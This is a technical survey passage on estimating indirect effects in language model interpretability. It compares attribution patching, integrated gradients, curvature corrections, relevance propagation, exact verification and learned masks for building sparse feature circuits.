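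Attribution patching scores every layer with a single backward pass. Integrated gradients needs separate passes for each sublayer, because overwriting a later node cuts its connection to earlier ones. If one run overwrote the residual stream after both layer 2 and layer 4 with interpolated values, the stream after layer 4 would no longer depend on anything before it. The backward pass would stop there, and every feature in layer 2 would get a gradient of zero. If the run overwrote only the stream after layer 2, layer 4's activations would be computed from those interpolated values. They would not lie on the straight line between layer 4's own two activations, and the inputs to layer 4 would not be clean.

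Marks and colleagues therefore describe the extra computation as proportional to N and to the network's serial depth, the number of stages that must run one after another. Pythia-70M has 19 SAEs, so processing each separately takes 19 × 10 = 190 forward passes and 190 backward passes for every pair of inputs. Storing the clean and patch activations takes two more forward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to 572 forward passes, against 4 for attribution patching. Gemma-2-2B has 78 SAEs and would need 780 forward and 780 backward passes.

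Integrated gradients still takes less compute than exact measurement. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", where only one token position differs, patching up to 3,750 nodes takes between six and seven times as much compute as integrated gradients. With five positions to score, the ratio is about 33, because the number of nodes grows with the length of the text but the number of interpolated runs does not. An implementation could also start each run at the sublayer under study, since everything before it stays the same.

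In the early version of their paper, Marks and colleagues justified the computation that integrated gradients requires by pointing to the small size of their model. In the published version, they use integrated gradients for Gemma-2-2B too.

### Where integration improves the estimates

Marks and colleagues compared both approximations with the exact indirect effects of SAE features and errors at individual token positions. They used 30 inputs in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". Attribution patching was inaccurate mostly for nodes in the MLP of layer 0 and the residual stream of the early layers, where it underestimated the effects. Integrated gradients gave much closer estimates there, so they used it in their main experiments.

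This is probably because the stream holds little besides the word's own embedding at that stage. Replacing "athlete" with "athletes" therefore changes a large share of the vector, and every later layer can respond nonlinearly. The estimates are too low, which suggests that the clean activations often lie on a flat part of the curve, as in the saturating example.

The exact values in this comparison came from patching one node at a time, so they measure solo effects. If the integrated scores came from joint paths, as the description by Hanna and colleagues implies, they could agree with the exact values only where features of the same sublayer interacted little. The interactions seem to have been mild for this sentence structure. However, the evidence is thin because the comparison used one grammatical construction and 30 inputs, and was made visually, without an error figure. It doesn't show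 that joint scores would be equally close for behaviours in which several features substitute for each other.

### Moving the embeddings instead

Hanna and colleagues avoid the dependence on depth by interpolating only once, at the input. They blend the token embeddings of the clean and patch inputs, run the model on each blend, and collect gradients at every layer in the same backward pass. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), scores the edges between attention heads and MLPs. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

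(z_u,patch − z_u,clean) · (1/K) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(e_patch + (k/K)(e_clean − e_patch))

Here z_u is the output of u, e is the sequence of token embeddings, ∇ᵥ is the gradient with respect to the input of v, and L is the negative of the metric. The sum runs from k = 1 to K, so it includes the clean input but not the patch input. Marks and colleagues do the reverse. With K = 1 the method reduces to ordinary attribution patching of edges. Hanna and colleagues use K = 5, which takes five forward and five backward passes for the whole network, plus a run on the patch input to store its activations.

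The drawback is that completeness no longer holds for internal nodes. The embeddings move in a straight line, but a node deeper in the model usually follows a curve at an uneven pace. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate e, which goes from 1 to 0, a node computes a = e², and the metric is a². Removing the node's activation changes the metric by −1. The metric's slope with respect to a is 2a = 2e², which averages 2/3 as e moves evenly, so EAP-IG with many steps gives −2/3. Moving a itself in a straight line gives an average slope of 1 and the correct answer of −1. Every other node is also partway between its clean and patch states during the run, so even redundant components in different layers move together.

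Unlike attribution patching, EAP-IG also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the gradient of that metric is not zero at the blends.

Hanna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small, a model with 32,491 edges of this kind. On each task, its circuits were at least as faithful as those from attribution patching. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement, where attribution patching's circuit was entirely unfaithful until it had 1,000 edges. Attribution patching had missed the edge from the embeddings to the layer 0 MLP, which the other methods all scored highly. Marks and colleagues saw attribution patching underestimate effects at the same place in a different model, so the weakness is probably not specific to SAE features.

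EAP-IG was better than attribution patching at picking out roughly the fifty most important edges, and its scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task. More accurate estimates do not explain the improvement, because EAP-IG's total error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all the edges matched the ranking from exact patching less closely than attribution patching's did. Most edges matter so little that their order makes no difference. A method for choosing a circuit can therefore work despite large errors if they don't hide the few edges the behaviour depends on.

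Varying the number of steps supports the same conclusion. Two steps gave poor circuits on one of the three tasks tested, but any larger number worked about equally well. An even simpler method averages the gradients on the clean input and the patch input, with no points in between. EAP-IG beat it only on subject-verb agreement. In the saturating example, this simple average gives (0 + 1)/2 × (−3) = −1.5, a poor estimate that still keeps the feature on the list. Two steps of EAP-IG would take the gradient at 1.5 and 3, where the function is flat, and miss the feature.

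Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG performed about as well as the slower version that interpolates each sublayer separately. It also outperformed, on five of the six tasks, software that interpolates the outputs of all components at once, even though later components depend on earlier ones. There is therefore little reason to run separate passes for each sublayer when circuits are made of heads and MLPs. Hanna and colleagues did not run the same test on SAE features, where the main evidence is still Marks and colleagues' comparison with exact effects.

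*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to find circuits for editing a model's knowledge, on the grounds that saturated gradients would leave out important intermediate nodes. But much of a straight line between two inputs can also lie in saturated regions. In the saturating example, two thirds of the path contributes nothing, so using few steps may leave very few useful gradients. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line with a path intended to reduce saturation.

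EAP-GP's gains are largest for small circuits. On a task that asks for the capital of a country, with only 0.8 percent of the edges kept, attribution patching scored 44 percent, EAP-IG 75 percent and EAP-GP 83 percent. With 3.2 percent of the edges, the scores were 87, 92 and 94 percent. On subject-verb agreement, EAP-GP led for smaller circuits, but EAP-IG was slightly ahead once the circuit contained 2 percent of the edges or more. These figures are hard to compare with those of Hanna and colleagues. On agreement, *EAP-GP* reports a score of 90 percent for attribution patching with 0.8 percent of the edges, but Hanna and colleagues had found its circuit useless at that size. The next section compares integrated gradients with corrections based on second derivatives, which are meant to account for the curve without following a path.

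## Where the estimates go wrong and how they are corrected

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared their edge scores with exact patching in a four-layer model completing the documentation of Python functions. To their surprise, the two agreed only weakly, with an R² of 0.27, meaning that a straight line through the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects. They concluded from the line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are. The figures don't quite support that, because noise in the estimates alone could produce a slope of about one half. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and the slope of a least-squares line is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, so the estimates and the exact effects must have had nearly the same spread.

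Some edges had scores that were much too high. When Syed and colleagues moved one of them gradually from its clean value to its patch value, the metric rose quickly and then flattened, so extrapolating from the slope at the clean value overestimated the effect. The other outliers had similar curves. Syed and colleagues suggested using attribution patching to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC, the slower algorithm based on exact patching, on the rest. On this task, the combination recovered the known circuit better than attribution patching alone.

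A second check of this kind helps only if the first selection includes the important nodes. Kramár and colleagues so looked for nodes whose effects are large but whose estimated effects are close to zero. They found two common causes of this error and added a remedy for each to attribution patching. They call the resulting method AtP*.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

An attention head computes a match score between the query vector from the current position and the key vector from each position it can read. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of its match score relative to the others. This function is almost flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1.

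Suppose a head attends almost entirely to one name, with a relative match score of 6. Its attention weight on that name is 0.9975, and the slope is only 0.0025 per unit of score. If patching the key lowers the score to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. Attribution patching predicts a change of 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.02, which is about 45 times too small.

AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model:

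estimate = (patched weights − clean weights) · (gradient of the metric with respect to the weights)

For a query, the correction combines the stored patch query with the stored clean keys. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. On one pair of prompts in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that the uncorrected estimates ranked many queries and keys with large effects far too low, and the correction moved most of them up.

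The other cause is cancellation. A node can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly by changing later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If attribution patching estimates the indirect effect as −0.99, a 10 percent error, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

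The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. The node's score is then

(1/(L − 1)) Σₗ |estimate with layer l blocked|

The divisor is L − 1 because a node's score is zero when its own layer is blocked. Suppose the model in the example has twelve layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 0.10)/11 = 0.10. It matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, since GradDrop just aims to keep such nodes from being missed. GradDrop also discards the sign of the effect.

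Kramár and colleagues found evidence of cancellation in the three neurons that GradDrop helped most. They divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios for two of them were 5.35 and 12.2, so other paths must have cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the error there too, it happened between indirect paths.

GradDrop could score sparse features without modification, and would need six backward passes per pair of inputs in Pythia-70M. The softmax correction would be harder to apply to features. A query or key feeds into a single softmax, but a feature in the residual stream changes the queries and keys of many later heads, and recomputing all of those for every feature would take nearly as much computation as patching each feature.

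### Correcting for curvature

*When Attribution Patching Lies* gives a more general account of the error. If Δ is the exact effect of changing an activation by δ, and Δ̂ is the estimate from attribution patching, then

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The first term on the right is the curvature term from the Taylor expansion, where H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). The remainder Φ(δ) is no larger than L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ is an upper bound on how fast the second derivatives change along the step. Halving the step divides the curvature term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight. For small steps, adding the curvature term to the estimate should therefore remove most of the error.

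The plural-noun feature can illustrate this. Let the metric's slope at activation a be 0.35 − 0.03a + 0.001875a², which gives the exact effect of 1.20 when a goes from 0 to 4. Attribution patching uses only the first number and estimates 1.40. The second derivative at 0 is −0.03, so the curvature term is

½ × (−0.03) × 4² = −0.24

and the corrected estimate is 1.16. The error shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04.

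For a node with 512 coordinates, H would have 262,144 entries, but the correction uses only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. An ordinary backward pass gives the gradient g. A second backward pass, applied to the single number g · δ, gives Hδ without writing out H.

If the step is too large for one curve of this kind, the multi-step version divides it into K equal parts. It computes a new gradient and curvature term at the start of each part and adds up the results. The bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/K². In the example, two parts give an estimate of 1.19 and five give 1.198.

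The curvature comes mainly from the layers after the node. In three families of models, the second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 percent. *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives this as a reason that local repairs such as AtP* are incomplete. In its test on Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4 to 2.9 percent, while a single Hessian correction reduced it to 1.0 percent. On neurons, AtP* reduced the error from 35.2 to 33.8 percent, and the Hessian correction reduced it to 11.7 percent. The comparison is weak evidence about the original AtP*, because the researchers had to write their own version and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients where a component's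 activation region changes, rather than as blocking one layer at a time.

The main results use a stricter measure. It is the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The indirect-object task is the one with John and Mary. In the factual task, the model must complete a fact after one token of the prompt is replaced with a random one.

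| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |

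On Pythia-410M, correcting once for the curvature at the clean end of the path more than doubled the error, because the patch was so large that the curvature was different further along. Splitting the correction into five smaller steps fixed this. With the same number of backward passes, five-step correction tied with integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and was slightly better on the other two.

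The remaining errors are puzzling because integrated gradients moved one head at a time in these tests and should therefore reproduce the exact effect with enough steps. But on Gemma's factual task, the error of both methods levelled off near 40.6 percent. On Pythia-410M, increasing the steps from 10 to 35 left integrated gradients with an error of 18.47 percent, slightly worse than before. When two different methods settle on the same error, they have probably both converged, and curvature can't explain the error that remains. A mismatch between the intervention that the gradients describe and the one used for the exact measurement would produce this pattern. The large improvements on GPT-2 and Llama are easier to trust than the absolute error levels on the factual tasks.

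### A score for unreliable estimates

The curvature term also indicates which estimates to distrust. *When Attribution Patching Lies* defines a reliability score

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. Despite its name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. In the plural-noun example it is 0.24/1.40 = 0.17. Near 1, the correction is as large as the estimate and could cancel it or double it.

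An attention head that detects repeated names in GPT-2 had an exact effect of 0.765 on the indirect-object task, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, low enough to be left out of a circuit of twenty heads. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score, the size of this correction divided by the original estimate, was 0.23/0.174 = 1.32.

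On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It also flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of those had errors that large. The researchers recommend computing the score everywhere and correcting only the nodes it flags. But the score contains the same curvature term as the one-step correction, so anyone who has computed the score can correct every node without extra computation. Flagging saves work only if the next step is slower, such as the multi-step version or an exact measurement.

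### Changing the backward pass

Other methods keep the three passes of attribution patching and change the rules of the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a network's output backwards and divides it among each layer's inputs. A node's score becomes ρ · (a_patch − a_clean).

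RelP's rules treat certain quantities as constants and leave the gradients of linear layers unchanged. Normalisation steps divide the residual stream by a measure of its size, and RelP holds this divisor fixed. Activation functions such as GELU multiply their input x by a factor that depends on x, and RelP holds this factor fixed too. This replaces the slope of the curve at the current point with the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Some models multiply two signals together in their MLPs, and RelP halves each signal's coefficient to avoid counting the product twice.

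An extreme case makes the normalisation rule easier to understand. Suppose that the stream contains only one feature, with activation 5, and that normalisation rescales the stream to length one. The result is the same whether the activation is 5, 6 or 0.1, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching predicts that ablating the feature does nothing. In reality, ablation leaves an empty stream. If the metric is 2 when the feature is present and 0 when the stream is empty, the true effect is −2. With the divisor fixed at 5, the slope is 2/5 and the estimate is

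(2/5) × (0 − 5) = −2

which is exactly right. But if a patch input only halved the activation to 2.5, the true effect would be zero and the fixed divisor would give −1. Freezing the divisor is therefore a better approximation for some interventions and a worse one for others. For a feature that makes up a small part of the stream, the divisor barely moves and the two methods nearly agree at that step.

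Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP in eight models on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, by correlating its scores with the exact effects. For MLP outputs, using RelP instead of attribution patching raised the correlation from 0.195 to 0.992 in GPT-2 small and from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 large. For the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, it raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.769. Attention outputs improved less in most models, and in GPT-2 small the correlation fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. This is unsurprising, because the experiments used no special rule for attention. In the largest model, Qwen2-7B, RelP's correlations were all higher than attribution patching's, but none exceeded 0.622. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so scores that were all double the exact effects would still have a correlation of 1.

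GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, alters the gradients through the softmax and normalisation. Because attention weights add up to 1, lowering one raises the others. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions that contain the same information. If the match score of one position falls, the head attends more to the other and its output stays the same, so the gradient for each score is zero. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies*, GIM removes the part of the softmax gradient that represents this compensation.

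By the stricter measure, GIM was worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, its error was 54.71 percent, compared with 18.07 percent for attribution patching. The exception was a task in which GPT-2 completes a year with a later one, where GIM's error was 41.35 percent and attribution patching's was 44.06 percent. In the separate comparison on Pythia-410M, which covered all the components rather than just the five most important, GIM did better than attribution patching, with errors of 2.6 percent on heads and 31.4 percent on neurons.

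The poor results are probably because GIM's developers designed it to find faithful circuits of edges, and accuracy on individual nodes is a poor test of that. Exact patching of one node lets the rest of the head compensate, so a redundant position has a small individual effect, and a method that ignores compensation will overstate it. A circuit may still need that position, since removing both copies destroys the information.

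### Measuring a few nodes exactly

The simplest correction is to verify the nodes with the largest estimates by measuring their effects exactly. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the unchecked nodes to look for important ones, and use the results to put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

Verification tells a researcher nothing about the size of the unchecked effects. Guided-AP, published in October 2026 by Zhang and colleagues, uses some of the exact measurements to improve those as well. The method relies on the observation that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons, it works as follows:

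1. Score every neuron with attribution patching, sort the neurons by the size of their scores, and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Measure eight neurons from each group exactly, 64 in total, and record each residual, the exact effect minus the estimate.
3. Add the median of the 64 residuals to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron.
4. Use another 192 exact measurements on the neurons with the largest scores.

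If five residuals were −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and +0.40, the median would be −0.02, but the mean would be +0.064, which would shift most of the estimates in the wrong direction. The 64 neurons also have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the neurons with the largest scores instead, the average error on two of the three tasks was nearly double that of verification alone.

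With the representative sample and the same running time as verification, Guided-AP had an average error 17 percent lower on the indirect-object task, 20 percent lower on subject-verb agreement and 26 percent lower on factual completion. The comparison used 100 prompts per task and three layers of the model.

A smaller test, with 30 prompts per task, measured the effect of verification alone. Here the error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects. Attribution patching had an error of 1.47 percent on the indirect-object task, 1.83 percent on factual completion and 1.40 percent on agreement. Verification reduced these errors to 1.29, 1.73 and 0.91 percent, while Guided-AP reached 0.95, 1.23 and 0.72 percent. Attribution patching was thus already quite accurate for these neurons, and the reductions of 17 to 26 percent apply to a small error.

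They also make little difference to which neurons a researcher would select. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order, except that it can change whether a positive or a negative score is larger in absolute value. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP is more useful when the sizes of many small effects matter.

The running times on the indirect-object task put the Hessian corrections in a less favourable light. The corrections and integrated gradients were applied to only 256 neurons per layer:

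| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Verification of the largest scores | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| One-step Hessian correction | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step Hessian correction | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time, eight points | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Exact measurement of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

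Five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring every neuron exactly, because patching a neuron takes one forward pass, while correcting it takes a forward pass and two backward passes at every step. *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes to avoid this by computing one Hessian-vector product for all the components together and reading off each component's share. But each share includes both the component's own curvature and its interactions with all the others. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the interactions were typically 77 times as large as a head's own curvature when all 1,152 heads were included. On this evidence, Hessian corrections help to explain why estimates fail, but exact measurement is a faster way to fix individual estimates.

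Averaging over many prompts does not remove the errors, because a component's error tends to recur across prompts. Guided-AP can learn these recurring errors from calibration prompts. For attention heads on factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75 to 79 percent in two models. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 percent, probably because the calibration had favoured heads with large scores. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues estimate that it saved more computation than the calibration required after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. Marks and colleagues averaged over about 300 pairs, so verification would probably have suited their analysis better.

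### The evidence on sparse features

Most of these tests cover attention heads and neurons, and Zhang and colleagues leave sparse features to future work. However, an appendix to *When Attribution Patching Lies* compares estimated with exact effects for individual SAE features. On 50 indirect-object prompts, it covers about 2,500 features with a measurable effect at each of layers 5 and 9 in the residual stream of GPT-2 small.

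Ordinary attribution patching was almost perfect there, with a correlation with the exact effects of 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. The one-step Hessian correction reduced the average absolute error by 81.5 percent at layer 5 and 85.5 percent at layer 9, but the uncorrected errors were already tiny, at 0.000048 and 0.000669. In another experiment, the same researchers patched GPT-2 small's residual stream as a whole vector, and attribution patching had a median error of 42.1 percent. The tasks and measures differ, but we would expect this contrast if splitting a large change into many small ones makes the effect of each nearly linear.

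This result leaves the question open for early layers. Marks and colleagues found their largest errors in the layer 0 MLP and the first few layers of the residual stream, and the appendix tests neither. The appendix also scores only features, whereas an error node is a whole vector that can change by a large amount in one step.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on features by building whole circuits for three kinds of subject-verb agreement, using the SAEs that Marks and colleagues had trained for Pythia-70M. The circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, although RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching. The researchers did not compare each feature's score with its exact effect. Because choosing a circuit only requires ranking the features, RelP may have ranked them well without estimating their effects accurately.

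For features in the middle and later layers, attribution patching followed by verification therefore seems reasonable. In Pythia-70M, scoring 300 pairs takes the equivalent of about 1,200 forward passes, and measuring the top 100 features exactly on every pair adds 30,000. Integrated gradients in every sublayer would take about 171,600. Verification would still miss any early feature whose estimate is close to zero, so the first layers need integrated gradients or another method that does not rely only on the slope at the clean value.

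## Choosing the nodes and connecting them

An estimated indirect effect belongs to one node on one input. To turn thousands of these estimates into a circuit, researchers have to combine them over a dataset, decide which nodes to keep, and work out which of those nodes act on which. Marks and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. For every input or pair of inputs, estimate the indirect effect of each feature and error node at each token position.
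2. If the texts do not share a template, add up each node's scores over the positions in the text.
3. Average each node's score over the dataset.
4. Keep the nodes whose average has an absolute value above the node threshold, T_N.
5. Score the edges between the remaining nodes, combine those scores in the same way, and keep the edges whose absolute average exceeds an edge threshold, T_E.

Because the thresholds apply to absolute values, a circuit includes nodes that work against the behaviour as well as nodes that support it. In Marks and colleagues' diagrams, blue nodes help the model choose the right verb and red nodes push it towards the wrong one.

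### Combining scores over positions and inputs

The sentences in the agreement datasets follow templates. In sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees", the second word is always the subject and the fifth is always a noun that should not affect the main verb. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the same feature at two positions as two separate nodes. A plural-noun feature at the second word helps determine the verb, while the same feature at the fifth word may cause mistakes. Separate nodes also let the circuit show information moving from the subject to the end of the clause.

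In ordinary text, the tenth word of one passage doesn't correspond to the tenth word of another. Suppose a feature for doctors scores 0.18 on a text that begins "The doctor" and 0.16 on one that begins "Doctor Johnson". Keeping positions separate would give two nodes, each active on only one text, with averages of 0.09 and 0.08 across the two texts. A threshold of 0.1 would discard both. Adding over positions first gives a single node with an average of 0.17, which passes.

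The sum no longer shows where in the text the feature acted, and effects of opposite sign at different positions cancel. Summing also favours features that are active on many tokens, since an effect of 0.01 at each of twenty positions adds up to 0.20.

Scores can cancel across inputs too. Take three features, two inputs and a threshold of 0.1:

| Feature | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average | Average of absolute values |
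|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The researcher keeps only B if they average the effects across inputs before taking the absolute value, as Marks and colleagues do. Averaging the absolute values would also keep A, which has by far the largest effect on each input but no consistent direction.

Whether a feature behaves like A depends partly on how the researcher defines the metric. Suppose the dataset contains pairs that go from singular to plural and pairs that go from plural to singular, and the metric is always log P("are") − log P("is"). Every feature that carries grammatical number would then score positive on half the pairs and negative on the other half, and these scores would cancel out in the average. Marks and colleagues avoid this by defining the metric for each pair as the log probability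 of the verb that suits the patch input minus that of the verb that suits the clean input. A grammatical number feature then scores positive in both directions.

With the metric set up this way, averaging the signed scores is suited to finding the parts of a mechanism that do the same job across the dataset. Averaging absolute values is better for finding everything that matters on individual inputs, including features that help with some words and hurt with others. However, it can also select features that have no real effect. If such a feature's estimated scores are +0.12 and −0.12, they cancel in the signed average, but their absolute values average 0.12, which is enough to pass. Both rules miss rare causes, because a feature that scores 2.0 on one input in a hundred and zero on the rest averages only 0.02.

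### A fixed threshold or a fixed number of nodes

When the metric is a difference of two log probabilities, a node threshold has a direct meaning. A node with an effect of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e^0.1, or about 1.105, so a threshold of 0.1 discards nodes that change the ratio by less than about 10 percent. Marks and colleagues did not hold to one such standard, though. These are some of the thresholds behind their published diagrams:

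| Behaviour | Model | Node threshold | Edge threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a relative clause | Pythia-70M | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | Gemma-2-2B | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | Pythia-70M | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Simple agreement | Pythia-70M | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Classifying professions from biographies | Pythia-70M | 0.1 | 0.01 |
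| Continuing a numbered sequence | Pythia-70M | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Predicting "to" before an infinitive | Pythia-70M | 0.25 | 0.001 |

They chose the values by hand so that each circuit would be small enough to label and still show every type of feature. For agreement across a relative clause, this gave a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and one of 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Each circuit accounted for about a fifth of its model's performance. The threshold controlled the size of the circuit and could also remove a whole stage of it. With a threshold of 0.5, Gemma's circuit for prepositional phrases has only one node before layer 13 of 26. Its circuit for relative clauses, with a threshold of 0.073, has noun-number features from the first layer onwards. The model uses mostly the same features for both sentence structures, so the difference probably comes from the threshold.

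The alternative is to keep a fixed number of nodes, such as the 100 with the largest absolute averages. This makes it easier to compare methods or models whose scores are on different scales. The disadvantage is that a fixed number doesn't adjust to how widely the computation is spread across nodes. Keeping 100 nodes includes many irrelevant ones if only ten matter, and leaves out important ones if a thousand do.

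Node counts are also misleading when circuits contain error nodes. An error node counts as one node, although in Pythia-70M it is a vector of 512 numbers. Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, point out that judging circuits by node count favours worse SAEs. A worse SAE leaves more of the activation in its error node, so a circuit that includes this node needs fewer features to reach the same performance.

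Both rules select nodes from the top of the same ranked list and differ only in where they stop, so neither can correct a mistake in the ranking.

### Why the highest-scoring nodes may not be the best set

An indirect effect measures a node's importance while the rest of the model is intact, but a circuit has to work with nearly everything else removed. A node with a large indirect effect may therefore be useless in the circuit.

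Suppose an early feature raises the metric by 0.5 through ten later features, each of which passes on 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the early feature stays in the circuit and all ten later ones drop out. Once the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, the early feature can no longer affect the output. Caples and colleagues call such features "orphaned" and suspect that they explain why circuits chosen by integrated gradients performed poorly in their experiments. They propose to check this by recomputing the scores inside the finished circuit and looking for features that have a large effect in the full model but none in the circuit.

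Features that only work together cause similar trouble. Let five features all have activation 1, and let the metric be

m = f₁f₂f₃ + 0.8f₄ + 0.8f₅

Removing any of the first three nodes lowers the metric by 1, while removing f₄ or f₅ lowers it by 0.8. If the circuit can have only two nodes, ranking nodes by these effects selects two of the first three. The product is 0 without all three, so this circuit has a metric of 0. Keeping f₄ and f₅ instead would give 1.6.

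The effects in this example are exact, so better estimates would not have improved the choice. *S^3martCirc* (2026) provides some evidence that this happens in real models. Its method trains a mask over all the nodes together. On an acronym task in GPT-2, removing the nodes it chose lowered accuracy by 97.5 percent. Removing the nodes chosen by activation patching, the strongest of the other methods, lowered it by 54.7 percent, even though activation patching measures each effect exactly. The *S^3martCirc* method also uses interpretations of what the nodes do, so the mask may not explain the whole difference.

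Testing every possible set of components is impractical. A complete causal account of n components takes 2ⁿ forward passes, which is more than a million for twenty components (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, *Matryoshka Attribution*, 2026). ACDC, the edge-testing algorithm from earlier sections, instead goes through the edges one at a time and removes each edge if the metric stays within a tolerance of the full model's value without it (*CircuitKIT*, 2026). Each test therefore takes earlier removals into account, but the result depends on the order of the tests (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026).

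### Learning which nodes to keep

A learned mask chooses the nodes jointly. Each node i gets a number αᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model runs with the node's value set to

αᵢ · (its own value) + (1 − αᵢ) · (its replacement value)

where the replacement may be the node's average over the dataset or its value on the patch input. Gradient descent then adjusts all the αᵢ to make the masked model perform the task while keeping their sum small. A penalty weight λ sets the balance between the two aims. By the end of training, each αᵢ should be close to 0 or 1, and the nodes near 1 form the circuit. In the five-feature example, a mask with room for two nodes could discover that f₁ and f₂ achieve nothing without f₃.

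*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) had already used masks for the edges between ordinary model components, on the grounds that a gradient score ignores whether the other edges are present. Caples and colleagues applied the idea to SAE features in Gemma 9B, a model more than four times the size of Gemma-2-2B. Instead of using three SAEs in every layer, they placed four in the residual stream, about ten layers apart. Later layers get all their information about the text through the stream, so these four points are enough to control what they receive. The researchers trained a separate mask for each position in the template and replaced masked features with their average at that position. They left out error nodes. They trained the masks so that the masked model would match the full model's logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers.

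They compared the masks with integrated gradients on four tasks. Two involved predicting the output of Python code, one was agreement across a relative clause, and one was the indirect-object task. The masks recovered more of the model's performance with fewer features on all four, and one circuit reached 95 percent faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. The size of the advantage varied a good deal. The two methods were fairly close on agreement, but circuits from integrated gradients never recovered even half of the performance on the Python task of looking up a name in a dictionary.

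Part of this gap may come from the design. Without error nodes, information survives only if the circuit contains suitable features at all four SAEs, so a ranking that omits one link breaks the whole chain of features. Marks and colleagues kept error nodes when they used integrated gradients, which makes broken chains less likely.

Integrated gradients did as well as the mask or slightly better on completeness, which Caples and colleagues measured as the performance that remained after removing the circuit from the full model. One would expect this if ranking by individual effects finds nodes that the model needs, while the mask finds a set that is sufficient. Removing the mask's 55-feature agreement circuit still reduced the model to chance. They also trained ten masks with different penalty weights and found that the features in smaller circuits nearly always reappeared in larger ones.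 They did not report varying the random starting point or the training data.

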